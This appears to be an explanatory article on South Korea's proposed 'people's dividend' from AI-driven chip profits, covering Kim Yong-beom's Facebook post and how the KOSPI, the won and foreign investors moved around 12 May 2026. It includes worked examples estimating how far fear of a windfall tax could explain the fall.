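# How investors reacted to South Korea's AI people's dividend proposal

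## The proposal and the stock market it reached

The people's dividend is a tentative proposal to return part of South Korea's gains from the artificial intelligence (AI) boom to its citizens. Kim Yong-beom, then chief policy adviser to President Lee Jae Myung, suggested it in a long Facebook post on the night of 11 May 2026. The boom had pushed up the profits of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two South Korean companies that make much of the memory used in AI data centres, along with the government's tax receipts and the stock market. The next day the KOSPI, the main index of the Korean stock exchange, fell sharply and then recovered part of the loss. Investors, politicians and journalists have disagreed since then about whether Kim's post contributed to the fall.

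The Korean term for the proposal is 국민배당금 (*gungmin baedanggeum*). Edaily's *또 김용범 국민배당금?* (2026) still used it when the idea came back in November, after Kim had left his job. *Gungmin* can mean "the people", "citizens" or "the nation", so English-language reports call the same proposal a "national", "citizen" or "public" dividend.

### Why investors read Kim's Facebook page

Kim was Chief Presidential Secretary for Policy in the presidential office, the Blue House. He was a visible figure on AI, and in late April he had briefed the press on Lee's meeting with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He also wrote a lot in public. Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* describes his posts as revealing the thinking of Lee's inner circle before official announcements, with no clear line between his own opinions and government policy.

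Investors were used to posts like Kim's earlier "KOSPI 7,500 and at the Threshold of 10,000", in which he argued that existing GDP statistics and revenue forecasts were failing to capture the chip boom and that the government should overhaul them. That argument leads directly to his post of 11 May. If official forecasts keep underestimating the boom, the government keeps collecting more tax than it planned for, and someone has to decide what to do with the money.

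The new post also matched what others in power were saying. Lee had long promoted an "AI basic society", in which institutions spread the gains from AI because AI might otherwise widen gaps in jobs and incomes. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) recounts that on 28 April Moon Geum-joo, a lawmaker in the ruling Democratic Party, called for a share of the gains from the chip boom to go to rural communities, arguing that farmers and fishermen had made sacrifices for the country's free trade agreements. Investors could therefore reasonably take the post as a hint about policy, even though the presidential office said on 12 May that Kim had given only his personal opinion.

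### What Kim argued

Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026) gives the fullest account in English of the post, which Kim titled "A Country at a Different Level: Korea's Long-Term Strategy for the AI Era". Most of the post is about industry. The dividend appears late in the post and depends on what comes before it.

Kim began by rejecting the usual view of the Korean economy as an exporter whose fortunes rise and fall with the chip cycle. He wrote that AI is a new kind of industrial infrastructure and that demand for memory chips now behaves differently. The early money went into data centres for training AI models. Then came infrastructure for running those models, followed by AI agents, national AI systems and robotics. Each layer needs more memory than the last, and in Kim's view the new layers add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Buyers also have to keep upgrading.

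He then argued that Korea was unusually well placed to supply all this. The United States is strong in design and platforms but has a thin manufacturing base. China can manufacture on an enormous scale but struggles to win foreign customers' trust. Korea makes memory, batteries, displays and power equipment within one supply chain. The combination of high technical barriers, very few producers and sustained demand might turn Korea into what Kim called a "technology monopoly" economy, earning excess profits (profits far above normal) year after year.

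The proposal depended on Kim's hypothesis that memory chips were no longer a cyclical business. If he was right, the surplus would last and the country needed a lasting rule for it. Otherwise, the surplus would disappear in the next downturn, and a permanent scheme would have nothing to pay out. Slow News' *Kim Yong-beom’s National Dividend Proposal Sparks Uproar*, a digest of the Korean press, cites projections that the chip cycle will turn down from 2029.

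Kim then wrote that excess profits in the AI era tend to concentrate among shareholders of the memory companies, key engineers, and people who own assets in and around Seoul. He expected much of the middle class to get indirect benefits, such as the extra purchasing power of a stronger won. But he argued that part of the gains should go back to everyone, because the whole population had spent half a century building the industrial base that made them possible.

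Kim's model was Norway, which in the 1990s began putting its oil revenues into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and spends the returns under fiscal rules. He contrasted this with South Korea's chip boom of 2021 and 2022, when the government also took in more tax than expected and, by his account, spent it without setting any principle beforehand. He thought the current boom could be far larger.

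Kim acknowledged that he was vague about what form the dividend would take, and he cared more about the principle than the programme. He said the money could pay down the national debt or build up a sovereign wealth fund. Other uses he listed were start-up assets for young people, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, support for artists, better pensions, and accounts to pay for retraining in the AI era. He did not specifically propose cash for every citizen, which is what the word "dividend" suggests to most people.

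He made the dividend conditional on excess tax revenue, meaning tax collected at existing rates beyond what the government had budgeted for. Without it, he said, the dividend was "a fantasy" in Financial News' translation and "a hollow idea" in Asia Business Daily's. The condition was not hard to meet. Corporate tax had brought in 85 trillion won in 2025, and Slow News reported that it was likely to bring in more than 120 trillion in 2026, although the government had already earmarked the extra for debt repayment, public funds and a supplementary budget. By December, *'깜짝' 초과세수 63조 국민에 나눠줄까* (Kim Hye-ji and Lee Kang, 2026) put the year's excess tax revenue at 63 trillion won.

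### Tax revenue or company profits?

Given that condition, the post is about how to spend money the state would collect anyway. But Kim kept switching between excess tax revenue, which belongs to the government, and excess profits, which belong to the company and its shareholders unless taxed.

Several of Kim's phrases, in the translations that Financial News published, sound like a claim on the profits. After the passage on Norway, he asked, "How do we institutionalize structural excess profits for society?" He said the key question of the AI era was "how to socially stabilize excess profits", and that Korea could become the first nation to return those profits "to human lives". The condition about tax revenue does not rule out this reading, because in the next sentence Kim warned against "letting the gains from those windfall profits flow away".

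The comparison with Norway also gave people who knew how its fund is financed a reason to wonder what Kim had in mind. Norway fills the fund largely from the state's stakes in oil and gas fields and from a special tax on oil companies' profits, on top of the ordinary company tax. Kim proposed neither for the chip industry, and he conceded that Korea's situation was different.

An example shows why shareholders would care. A country has one chipmaker and a flat company tax of 25% (round numbers, not Korea's real rates). The finance ministry expects the company to earn 60 trillion won and budgets for 15 trillion in tax. Because of the boom, the company earns 100 trillion and pays 25 trillion, which gives the government 10 trillion won of excess tax revenue. The government can hand that money to citizens, or it can go further and impose a windfall tax, an additional tax on excess profits. In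 this example, the windfall tax takes 20% of whatever the company earned above 60 trillion.

| Trillion won | No new policy | People's dividend from excess tax revenue | Dividend plus windfall tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary tax at 25% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Windfall tax | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Profit left for shareholders | 75 | 75 | 67 |
| Government money beyond the budget | 10 | 10 | 18 |

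Spending the excess tax revenue leaves the shareholders' after-tax profit at 75 trillion won, while the windfall tax cuts it to 67 trillion, or by almost 11%. How much the shares should fall depends on how long investors expect the tax to last. If they value the company at ten times its after-tax profit, it is worth 750 trillion won before the windfall tax. A one-year tax costs them 8 trillion, about 1% of that value. A tax of the same size every year costs them 80 trillion, nearly 11%. Kim had written that the gains should be "structurally returned to all citizens", which does not suggest a one-year tax.

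The distinction is also a bit less clean over time than it looks in the table, because chip profits can disappear, and the tax on them with it. The lawmaker Kim Jong-min (2026), in *(대전환 뉴딜)③대한민국은 계속 벌 수 있는가* ("Can South Korea keep earning?"), recalls that in 2023 Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won, the company paid no corporate tax for the first time in 52 years, and the government's revenue fell short by more than 56 trillion won. In a year like that, a government that had promised citizens a regular dividend would have to break the promise, borrow, or tax someone else. A well-built Norwegian-style fund would avoid the problem by saving in good years. Kim mentioned such a fund as an option but did not commit to it.

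News reports repeated the ambiguity. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) describes Kim's proposal as returning part of AI companies' excess profits to the public in one sentence, and as redistributing excess tax revenue in the next. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) reported that Kim wanted to pay the dividend "using taxes on AI profits", which could mean either the existing corporate tax or a new one. The caption of Park Yong-seok's cartoon *I have a dream*, in the *Korea JoongAng Daily*, described the scheme simply as sharing Samsung's and SK hynix's record profits with all Koreans.

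Kim later clarified that he meant only excess tax revenue, and Lee backed him on 13 May, as Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) reports. Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor of management whom the president had appointed vice-chair of his committee on regulatory reform, still called the dividend the product of a feudal view of the company and an infringement of shareholders' rights, according to Park Seo-young (2026), in *이병태 "국민배당은 봉건적 기업관 산물"*. Kim had not proposed a windfall tax, but the *Hankyoreh*, a left-leaning daily, argued in an editorial that excess tax revenue was too narrow a focus and that the country should also discuss sharing excess profits through funds or additional taxes.

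### Workers were asking for a share too

The bonus dispute at Samsung gave investors another reason to be sensitive about profits that week. The union wanted the company to set aside 15% of operating profit for bonuses and permanently abolish the cap on individual payouts. Management offered 10% plus special awards. The talks collapsed, and the union announced an 18-day strike starting on 21 May. Slow News cites analysts who expected Samsung's operating profit to reach 300 trillion won in 2026, so the union's demand would have come to about 45 trillion won.

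SK hynix set a precedent by accepting more generous bonus rules in 2025, which Samsung's workers could then cite, according to FXStreet's *Could Korea’s social agenda cool the world’s hottest market?* (2026). Samsung eventually agreed to bonuses worth hundreds of millions of won, according to Asia Business Daily's editorial *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?*, which treats the bonuses and the people's dividend as one debate.

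A bonus and a dividend from excess tax revenue are legally very different, but they were easy to link politically. A bonus comes out of the company's earnings before shareholders get anything, while a dividend from excess tax revenue costs the company nothing extra. Park Su-young, a lawmaker in the opposition People Power Party, described Kim's idea as a "corporate profit distribution system" that went one step beyond the unions' demands, and asked what money the companies would have left to invest. The question mattered for Samsung, which planned to spend more than 100 trillion won on facilities in 2026 alone.

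### A market that had more than tripled

The KOSPI closed at 7,822.24 on 11 May, up 85.6% from 4,214.17 at the end of 2025. FXStreet gives a gain of 88% for "mid May", but the figure could change considerably within days, and at the close on 12 May it was 81%. The index had already risen about 75% in 2025, more than any other major index, and by 11 May it had more than tripled since the start of that year.

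In *Decoupling and South Korea's new capitalism*, Keun Lee (2026) contrasts the 75% rally with economic growth of around 1% in 2025. Lee, an economist at Seoul National University who used to help lead the president's economic advisory council, attributes much of the rally to domestic causes, namely new rules for companies and a wave of small investors. FXStreet attributes most of it to AI.

The profit figures partly support both of them. The combined net profit of the 714 companies on the KOSPI rose by a third in 2025, to 189 trillion won. Share prices rose more than twice as fast, so investors were paying much more for each won of profit than a year earlier. Some of them were surely anticipating higher profits. Keun Lee cites forecasts that net profit will jump to 435 trillion won in 2026, and analysts expected Samsung alone to make 300 trillion won in operating profit, more than all 714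 companies made together in 2025. Keun Lee puts the market's price at 22 times earnings, against a historical average of 10 to 12. Investors who pay that much are counting on future profits, and they have to assume that shareholders will get to keep them.

President Lee had given them grounds to assume it. Korean shares had long been cheaper than shares elsewhere, a gap known as the Korea discount, partly because companies paid out so little to shareholders. In February 2024 the previous government started a campaign called the Corporate Value-Up Program to get companies to use their capital better. Lee went much further. In July 2025 an amendment to the Commercial Code gave directors a duty to protect shareholders' interests. A second amendment a month later required large companies to allow cumulative voting, which lets small shareholders pool all their votes behind a single candidate for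 the board. A third, in February 2026, required listed companies to cancel shares they buy back, within a year for new purchases and a year and a half for shares they already held, so that each remaining share has a larger claim on profits. Lee had also promised to raise the KOSPI, which stood at about 2,600 when he took office, to 5,000.

Kim's post was more awkward than it would have been under most governments because this administration had spent a year telling investors that companies should work for their shareholders. Kim, its policy chief, was now writing that the fruits of the boom were "not the exclusive result of specific companies". Investors who had bought shares because of the reforms could reasonably ask which statement described the policy.

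Fewer than six million South Koreans owned shares in 2018. By the spring of 2026 some 15 million did, more than a quarter of the population. The number of shareholders aged 20 to 40 had tripled since 2019, to 4.5 million. Many of them had watched house prices rise much faster than their incomes and saw the stock market as their remaining chance to build wealth. Kim had listed the memory companies' shareholders among the boom's big winners, which is true of the large shareholders. But young investors hold far less on average than older ones, and a 30-year-old with a few Samsung shares belonged both to the group Kim thought was gaining too much and to the group he wanted to help.

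Both groups depended heavily on two companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. The KOSPI weights its members by market value, and in May the two made up about 44% of it. By July Kim Jong-min wrote that two companies held up half the index, and he compared the country to someone standing on one leg. At a weight of 44%, a 10% fall in both companies' shares lowers the KOSPI by 4.4% even if no other share moves.

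## What happened to share prices on 12 May 2026 and in the days after

The KOSPI rose 324.24 points, or 4.32%, on Monday 11 May, from Friday's close of 7,498 to 7,822.24, its first close above 7,800. Kim published his post that night. Most accounts of Tuesday's fall measure it from Monday's close.

### The session of 12 May

Kim's post had been online overnight when trading began at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The KOSPI opened up 1.68% at 7,953.41 and soon reached 7,999.67. Asia Business Daily reports that the two big chipmakers also set records that morning, with SK hynix reaching 1,967,000 won and Samsung Electronics 291,500 won (the newspaper prints 2,915,000 won, with an extra zero).

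The KOSPI had lost some of its early gain before the main drop began. At 9:55 a.m. it stood at 7,922.08, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Holds in the 7,900 Range Ahead of 8,000* (2026). That was still 1.28% above Monday's close, but Samsung was up only 0.18%, about 2% below the record it had set less than an hour earlier. Shares in construction, securities and property companies were already falling.

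Heavy selling started at around 10 a.m. and took the KOSPI down to 7,421.71. It had recovered to 7,632.12 by 1:30 p.m. (Lim, 2026, *KOSPI Falls to as Low as 7,421, Trades Around 7,630*).

Asia Business Daily reports that losses widened again before the close, while Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index closes at 7,643.15* (2026) reports that the index trimmed its losses in the afternoon. Both could be true of different parts of the afternoon. The index closed only 11 points above its 1:30 p.m. level. Over those last two hours, Samsung recovered some ground and SK hynix lost more.

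| 12 May | KOSPI | Samsung Electronics | SK hynix | Foreigners' net selling so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:55 a.m. | +1.28% | +0.18% | +2.71% | 2.0 trillion won |
| 1:30 p.m. | −2.43% | −3.68% | −0.69% | 5.0 trillion won |
| Close | −2.29% | −2.28% | −2.39% | 5.6 trillion won |

(The percentages compare each price with Monday's close.)

The size of the KOSPI's fall on Tuesday 12 May depends on which levels are compared. At its low, the index was 400.53 points below Monday's close, the 5.1% fall that Bloomberg and many others reported. From the day's high to its low, it fell 577.96 points, or 7.2%. It then recovered a bit more than half of its loss from Monday's close and ended the day down 179.09 points, or 2.29%. That decline erased about 55% of Monday's gain, leaving the index 1.9% above Friday's close.

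### Which shares fell

Most shares on South Korea's main market fell. The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Closes Down Over 2% at 7,640* (2026) counts 733 that fell, 146 that rose and 20 that ended unchanged.

Samsung closed at 279,000 won and SK hynix at 1,835,000 won, according to DigitalToday. They fell about as much as the KOSPI did. The two companies make up about 44% of the index and account for roughly 80 of the 179 points it lost, so the other companies must have fallen by almost the same percentage on average. SK hynix closed 6.7% below the record it had set that morning, while Samsung closed 4.3% below its own record and the KOSPI 4.5% below its high.

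Several sectors with little direct connection to memory chips fell more than the index. Securities firms fell 6.25%, construction companies 5%, electricity and gas companies 3.86% and chemical companies 3.59%. The electrical and electronics sector, which includes both chipmakers, fell 2.29%, the same as the index. Telecoms companies rose 3.64%.

Share prices moved in different directions, even among companies that benefit from the AI boom. SK Square, the largest shareholder in SK hynix, fell 5.14%, more than twice as much as SK hynix, but Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes electronic components, rose 6.44%. The battery maker LG Energy Solution lost 5.34% and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries gained 3.21%. Hyundai Motor was up more than 5% just before 10 a.m. but ended the day flat.

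South Korea's second stock market, the KOSDAQ, lists smaller companies, many of them in technology and biotech. It also opened slightly higher but closed 2.32% lower. Wonik IPS, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, fell 11.72%, while several biotech companies rose, including LegoChem Biosciences, which gained 10.48%.

### Who sold and who bought

Foreign investors sold 5.63 trillion won more in KOSPI shares than they bought on 12 May, according to the Asia Business Daily. Domestic institutions, such as pension funds and asset managers, sold a net 1.21 trillion won, while individuals bought a net 6.68 trillion won. Because every sale has a buyer, these figures show who reduced or added to their holdings, but they don't show that any one group's decisions moved prices.

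Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Falls 2.3% to 7,643 After Nearly Touching 8,000* gives different figures, with foreigners' net selling at 6.62 trillion won and individuals' net buying at 7.98 trillion, perhaps because it includes trading on a second venue or after hours. The English versions of several Financial News reports misprint some of the day's amounts at a tenth of their real size, and two of them give the opening level as 7,593.41, with two digits swapped.

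Foreigners began selling before the index dropped at 10 a.m. By 9:55 a.m., while the index was still up, they had sold a net 2.0 trillion won, more than a third of the day's total. They sold another 3.0 trillion won over the next three and a half hours, which included the whole plunge and much of the recovery. They therefore sold faster on average before the drop than after it, but the first hour of a session is often the busiest, and the averages would hide a short burst of selling at 10 a.m.

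In that first hour, individuals and institutions bought what foreigners sold. Institutions were still slight net buyers at 1:30 p.m. but finished the day as net sellers of 1.2 trillion won, so nearly all of their net selling came in the last two hours, after the index had risen from its low.

Much of the selling was done through program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares at once. Program trades unrelated to price gaps between shares and futures came to 3.28 trillion won of net selling, according to Korean exchange data. Investors use these trades to reduce their exposure to Korean shares in general, but a basket that follows the index would still have much of its value in the two chipmakers. Foreigners were close to neutral in the futures market. The Asia Business Daily reported that they were net buyers of 80 billion won, while Korea Economic Daily reported that they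 were net sellers of 214 billion won. Both amounts are tiny compared with their share sales.

Foreigners had also been net sellers for several days. *KOSPI Ends Lower After Briefly Hitting 7,999* (Seo, 2026) dates the start of this selling to 7 May, three sessions before the market could react to Kim's post. The article's English text puts the four-day total at 1.93 trillion won, which can't be right because foreigners sold far more than that on 12 May alone. With the decimal point corrected, the total is 19.3 trillion won. On the KOSDAQ, foreigners bought a net 510 billion won on 12 May, even as that index fell.

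### The "$300 billion" figure

Some reports put the loss at more than $300 billion. One of them, GMT8 Press' *Pricing logic changes! South Korea faces the "side effects" of AI prosperity*, isn't a careful source. It gets Kim's name wrong and later gives the loss as $35 billion, which may be $350 billion with a zero missing.

The larger number is roughly right for one particular measurement. All the shares listed in South Korea were worth just over 7,000 trillion won at Monday's close, according to Financial News' *How High Will It Go?* (2026), or about $4.7 trillion at Tuesday's exchange rate. That total includes the KOSDAQ, so the following estimates are a little too high for the KOSPI alone:

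| Fall measured | Percentage | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| From the day's high to its low | 7.2% | $340 billion |
| From Monday's close to the low | 5.1% | $240 billion |
| From Monday's close to Tuesday's close | 2.3% | $110 billion |

The "more than $300 billion" figure measures the fall from the morning's high to the day's low. Shareholders who kept their shares through the end of the day had lost about a third of that on paper since Monday.

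### A record close, then a much bigger fall

The KOSPI opened lower again on Wednesday 13 May, at 7,513.65, and was down 2% a few minutes later. By 10:14 a.m. it had recovered nearly all of that loss (Financial News, *KOSPI opens lower, trims losses to reclaim the 7,600 level*, 2026). It closed up 2.63% at 7,844.01, recovering everything it had lost on 12 May and setting a record close about 22 points above Monday's.

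SK hynix rose 7.68% that day and closed above the record high it had reached on Tuesday morning. The Asia Business Daily's *Started Lower, Then Rebounded* (2026) links the buying to news that Jensen Huang, head of the AI chip company Nvidia, had joined President Trump's trip to Beijing. Hyundai Motor rose 9.91% and its parts supplier Hyundai Mobis rose 18.43%. Foreign investors still sold a net 3.76 trillion won of KOSPI shares.

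On Thursday the KOSPI rose another 1.75%. It reached 7,991.04 mid-morning, dropped below 7,900 and closed at 7,981.41 (Kim Hyun-jung, 2026, *KOSPI Comes Close to 8,000*). Samsung gained 4.23%.

The KOSPI finally crossed 8,000 on Friday 15 May, reaching 8,046.78 at about 9:28 a.m., and then fell for much of the day. It was down 3.56% at 1:01 p.m. and closed down 6.12% at 7,493.18. The fall set off a "sidecar", an exchange rule that briefly suspends program selling when index futures drop sharply. The Asia Business Daily's *Is It the "8,000-Point Curse"?* (2026) reports that every sector ended lower. Samsung lost 8.61% and SK hynix 7.66%, this time clearly more than the index. Lee Kyungmin, an analyst at Daishin Securities, attributed the fall to weaker American memory-chip shares, the union's demands at Samsung and fading hopes of a ceasefire between the United States and Iran.

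The following Monday, 18 May, the index soon fell more than 5%, and the exchange curbed program selling again at about 9:19 a.m., according to Kim Hyun-jung's *KOSPI Holds Above 7,500 as Foreign Investors and Retail Traders Battle* (2026). The drop was about as deep as the one on 12 May, but the index recovered all of it and closed up 0.31%.

| Date | KOSPI close | Change on the day | Foreigners' net selling |
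|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 May | 7,822.24 | +4.32% | 3.9 trillion won |
| Tuesday 12 May | 7,643.15 | −2.29% | 5.6 trillion won |
| Wednesday 13 May | 7,844.01 | +2.63% | 3.8 trillion won |
| Thursday 14 May | 7,981.41 | +1.75% | 2.2 trillion won |
| Friday 15 May | 7,493.18 | −6.12% | 6.3 trillion won |
| Monday 18 May | 7,516.04 | +0.31% | 3.7 trillion won |

Foreigners were net sellers on all six days, including the four when the index rose, but they sold most on the two days when it fell. Their daily net sales for the week of 11 to 15 May add up to 21.7 trillion won, or about $14.6 billion. *Foreign Capital Exodus Puts Pressure on South Korean Markets* (Miller, 2026) gives $13.2 billion for one week in mid-May. The two totals are reasonably close, given how much counts for a single day can differ.

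Miller also writes that this selling caused a 4% decline in the KOSPI. The index did fall 4.2% between Monday's close and Friday's. Over the full week, from one Friday's close to the next, it fell less than 0.1%, from 7,498.00 to 7,493.18. Monday's jump offset Friday's slump, and the moves in between mostly cancelled out too.

Foreigners had sold more than 100 trillion won of KOSPI shares in 2026, but exchange data cited by Bloomingbit show that their holdings still rose from 36.3% of the market's value at the end of 2025 to 39.2% at the close on 15 May. The shares they kept had gained more value than the shares they sold were worth.

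### The won

The won also fell on 12 May and, unlike the KOSPI, did not recover the next day. A dollar cost 1,472.4 won at Monday's close, according to the Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Closes Above 7,800 for the First Time*, and about 1,490 won on Tuesday, so the won lost around 1.2% of its value. In dollar terms, the KOSPI's 2.29% loss that day was about 3.4%.

On Wednesday, the KOSPI was at a record and the exchange rate was almost unchanged at 1,490.6 won to the dollar. Han Gyeong-u reported that a dollar cost 1,502.6 won in early trading on 18 May, which put the won about 2% below its level a week earlier.

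Foreigners kept selling Korean shares for the rest of the month. They sold a net 49 trillion won of shares on the KOSPI in May, according to the financial regulator's figures in Herald Business' *Foreign investors post 47 trillion won in net stock selling* (2026). About a ninth of that was on 12 May. The index first closed above 8,000 on 26 May, the thirteenth session in a row in which foreigners were net sellers, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Closes Above 8,000 for the First Time on Institutional Buying* (2026).

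## The case that talk of redistribution frightened investors

Bloomberg linked the fall of 12 May to Kim's post that day. Bloomberg Tax reported that his comments "fueled sharp swings" in Korean shares while investors "struggled to parse the scope of the proposals". The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal* quotes Bloomberg as saying more bluntly that the post "triggered the extreme volatility" in the market.

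Bloomberg also reported that some investors worried that Kim was hinting at extra taxes on chipmakers' profits, according to Kang's summary in *Bloomberg Says Kospi Whipsawed by ‘AI Citizen Dividend’ Remarks*. Samsung and SK hynix gave up their early gains, then rebounded after Kim said he was not proposing a windfall tax. The rebound strengthens the argument, because if fear of a tax pushed prices down, ruling out the tax should push them back up. But share prices often bounce after a steep drop anyway, because some investors buy whenever prices fall quickly, and South Korean individuals bought heavily that day.

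Homin Lee, a strategist at the Swiss bank Lombard Odier in Singapore, said the speed of the fall showed that "the trigger was Director Kim's unexpected comment", in the translation given by razomua.media's *Facebook Post Crashed South Korean Kospi by 5%*. Speed is some evidence of a trigger, since investors who gradually come to think that shares are expensive don't usually all sell on the same morning, but it isn't much evidence of which trigger it was. In early March, two months before Kim wrote his post, the KOSPI had lost nearly 20% in two days, according to Agarwal (2026) in *Plunge in South Korean stocks saps an astounding market ride for now*. The Asia Business Daily says the plunge on 12 May came immediately after Kim posted, but he had posted the night before.

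Other outlets went further than Bloomberg. Keown wrote in *Why the world's hottest stock market got derailed*, published in the American investment magazine *Barron's*, that the "very concept" of a windfall tax on AI is enough to frighten markets. Semafor wrote that Kim's suggestion "spooked investors". Choi, Kim and Yoon (2026) report that Singapore's *Straits Times* blamed both the proposal and the labour dispute at Samsung.

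Several of these reports repeat what Bloomberg or a wire service had already written. Their agreement shows how quickly the explanation spread, but adds little independent evidence that it was right.

In the investor research note *"National Dividend" For Excess Profits from Korean AI/Semiconductor Companies?*, Douglas Kim (2026) also wrote that the KOSPI fell "mainly due to concerns" about a dividend funded from chipmakers' excess profits. But he thought the government was highly unlikely to introduce one within the next year or two.

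Even an unlikely people's dividend could give investors a reason to sell, because a share price reflects profits many years ahead. Douglas Kim thought such a dividend could happen in five to ten years if companies develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Even a small chance of a large, permanent loss should lower the price today, but it is unclear whether it could lower it by as much as 5% in a morning.

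### How likely would a windfall tax have to be?

Suppose a permanent windfall tax takes a share *t* of Samsung's and SK hynix's after-tax profits every year. Before Kim's post, investors think there is no chance of such a tax. Afterwards, they think the probability is *p*. The value of the two companies should then fall by *p* × *t*. They make up about 44% of the KOSPI, so if no other share moves:

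Fall in the KOSPI = 0.44 × *p* × *t*

The index was down 5.1% at the day's low. For fear of a tax to explain that fall, *p* × *t*, the probability of the tax times its rate, would have to be about 11.6%. A 50% chance of a 23% tax would be enough.

| Fall to explain | *p* × *t* | Tax needed if its probability is 50% | Tax needed if its probability is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's close to Tuesday's close (2.3%) | 5.2% | 10% | 26% |
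| Monday's close to the low (5.1%) | 11.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Tuesday's high to the low (7.2%) | 16.4% | 33% | 82% |

Those are large changes of belief for one Facebook post to cause. The 20% windfall tax in the earlier chipmaker example cost shareholders almost 11% of after-tax profit. If Kim's post had made investors certain that such a tax would be levied every year forever, the KOSPI should have fallen by 4.7%, but it fell by more. If investors thought the probability of a tax was below 11.6%, even a tax that took all of the companies' profits could not explain the low.

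The closing prices are much easier to explain. Samsung and SK hynix each ended the day down about 2.3%, so for those two companies *p* × *t* only has to be 2.3%, which is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of a 23% tax. A reasonable investor could have believed that on 12 May, because the president's party had a majority in the National Assembly and The Star's *South Korea floats AI profit social tax as tech giants boom* (2026) reported that day that Kim had proposed "a tax on AI profits". The low may also overstate what most investors believed, because a rush of selling can push prices down temporarily before buyers step in.

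But a tax on only the two chipmakers can't explain the rest of the decline, which was more than half of the total. Investors would also have had to worry about taxes on other companies, or about something broader than taxes.

Kim had made the dividend depend on excess tax revenue, so *t* was zero for any investor who believed him. The predicted fall is then also zero, however likely the dividend is. Investors would therefore have feared lower profits only if they missed Kim's condition, doubted it, or expected the government to keep paying the dividend after the extra revenue ran out.

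### The assumptions behind the calculation

The 44% weight matters least. Caixin's *Korea’s AI-Fueled Stock Boom Sparks Rush by Chinese Investors* (2026) puts the two companies at "more than 40%" of the index. Using exactly 40% raises the *p* × *t* needed for the low from 11.6% to 12.8%.

The tax's permanence matters much more. If investors value a company at ten times its yearly after-tax profit, a tax that took a full year's profit would lower the company's value by about 10%. If that happened to both chipmakers, the KOSPI would fall by 4.4%. So even if investors were certain that the tax would take a full year's profit, that would not explain the day's low.

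Windfall taxes have often been temporary. Keown compares Kim's idea to the taxes that European countries put on oil companies after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Union's version took at least 33% of any profit more than 20% above a company's average for 2018 to 2021, and it covered only 2022, 2023 or both. A similar tax would take about a third of the after-tax profit of a chipmaker that earned five times its recent average and paid ordinary tax of 25%. If both South Korean chipmakers had to pay that for one year, their value would fall by about 3.3% and the KOSPI by 1.5%. Investors who were thinking of the European precedent had a reason to sell, but not as much as they did.

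The tax's starting date also matters, particularly for Douglas Kim's argument. If the chipmakers' profits stay level and investors require a return of 10% a year, about 62% of the companies' value comes from profits more than five years away, and 39% from profits more than ten years away. A tax starting in five years would therefore still cost shareholders well over half as much as one starting now. To explain the low, *p* × *t* would have to be about 19% for a tax starting in five years and 30% for one starting in ten.

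Those figures assume that the boom lasts. If chip profits collapsed after 2029, as some forecasters expected, a windfall tax in the 2030s would raise little. The tax was most threatening to investors who agreed with Kim that memory chips were no longer a cyclical business, but anyone he persuaded of that also had a good reason to buy Samsung shares. For the post to lower the share price, the threat of a tax had to outweigh the prospect of many more years of excess profits, or investors had to dismiss Kim's forecast while taking his politics seriously.

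The calculation also assumes that the companies would not change their behaviour. If a tax led Samsung to build fewer factories, its profits before tax would fall too, and its shares would fall by more than *p* × *t*. The opposition lawmaker Park Su-young had raised this concern about investment. The size of the extra fall would depend on the design of the tax. A tax that let companies deduct spending on new factories would discourage investment less than a tax on everything they earn.

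Finally, shareholders could lose money without any new tax. Leaving special awards aside, giving Samsung's union the 15% of operating profit it wanted, instead of the 10% on offer, would cut profit after bonuses by 5.6%. If Kim's post raised the union's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, say because the government now seemed to sympathise with people asking for a share, Samsung's value should fall by 2.2%. It fell by about that much by the close. Such a match is easy to produce when the probability can be chosen freely, but the example shows how the dividend and the labour dispute, which the *Straits Times* combined, could have lowered the share price together. The union had made a specific demand with a strike date attached, while readers were only guessing that there would be a windfall tax.

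### Uncertainty can lower prices by itself

Investors may also have sold because they no longer knew what to expect. The analyst Carolane de Palmas argued on FXStreet that merely discussing whether to target AI profits had exposed investors' anxiety and added "a new layer of uncertainty". Such uncertainty can raise the risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding a risky asset.

A small increase in the return investors require can lower share prices considerably. If a share earns 100 won a year forever and investors require 10%, they will pay 1,000 won for it. If they require 10.5%, they will pay 952 won, or 4.8% less, even though the company's expected profits haven't changed. An increase of half a percentage point is therefore almost enough to explain the low of 12 May. A higher risk premium can also lower the share prices of companies that wouldn't pay a chip tax, and most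 South Korean shares did fall that day.

A brief scare among investors can't lower share prices much by raising the return they require, unless they expect the uncertainty to go on for years. If they require 10.5% for one year and then go back to 10%, the share price falls by less than 0.5%.

*Uncertainty about Government Policy and Stock Prices*, a 2012 paper by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, models how policy changes affect share prices. In the model, investors don't know exactly how a policy affects companies' profits, but they learn by watching how companies do. A change in policy makes what they have learned much less useful, so share prices fall, on average, when the government announces one. The fall is larger if investors were very unsure what the government would do, or if only a short or mild downturn came before the announcement, because investors then weren't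 expecting a change.

The result about mild downturns fits Kim's post quite well. Kim suggested a new approach during a boom, while governments usually rethink economic policy when something has gone wrong.

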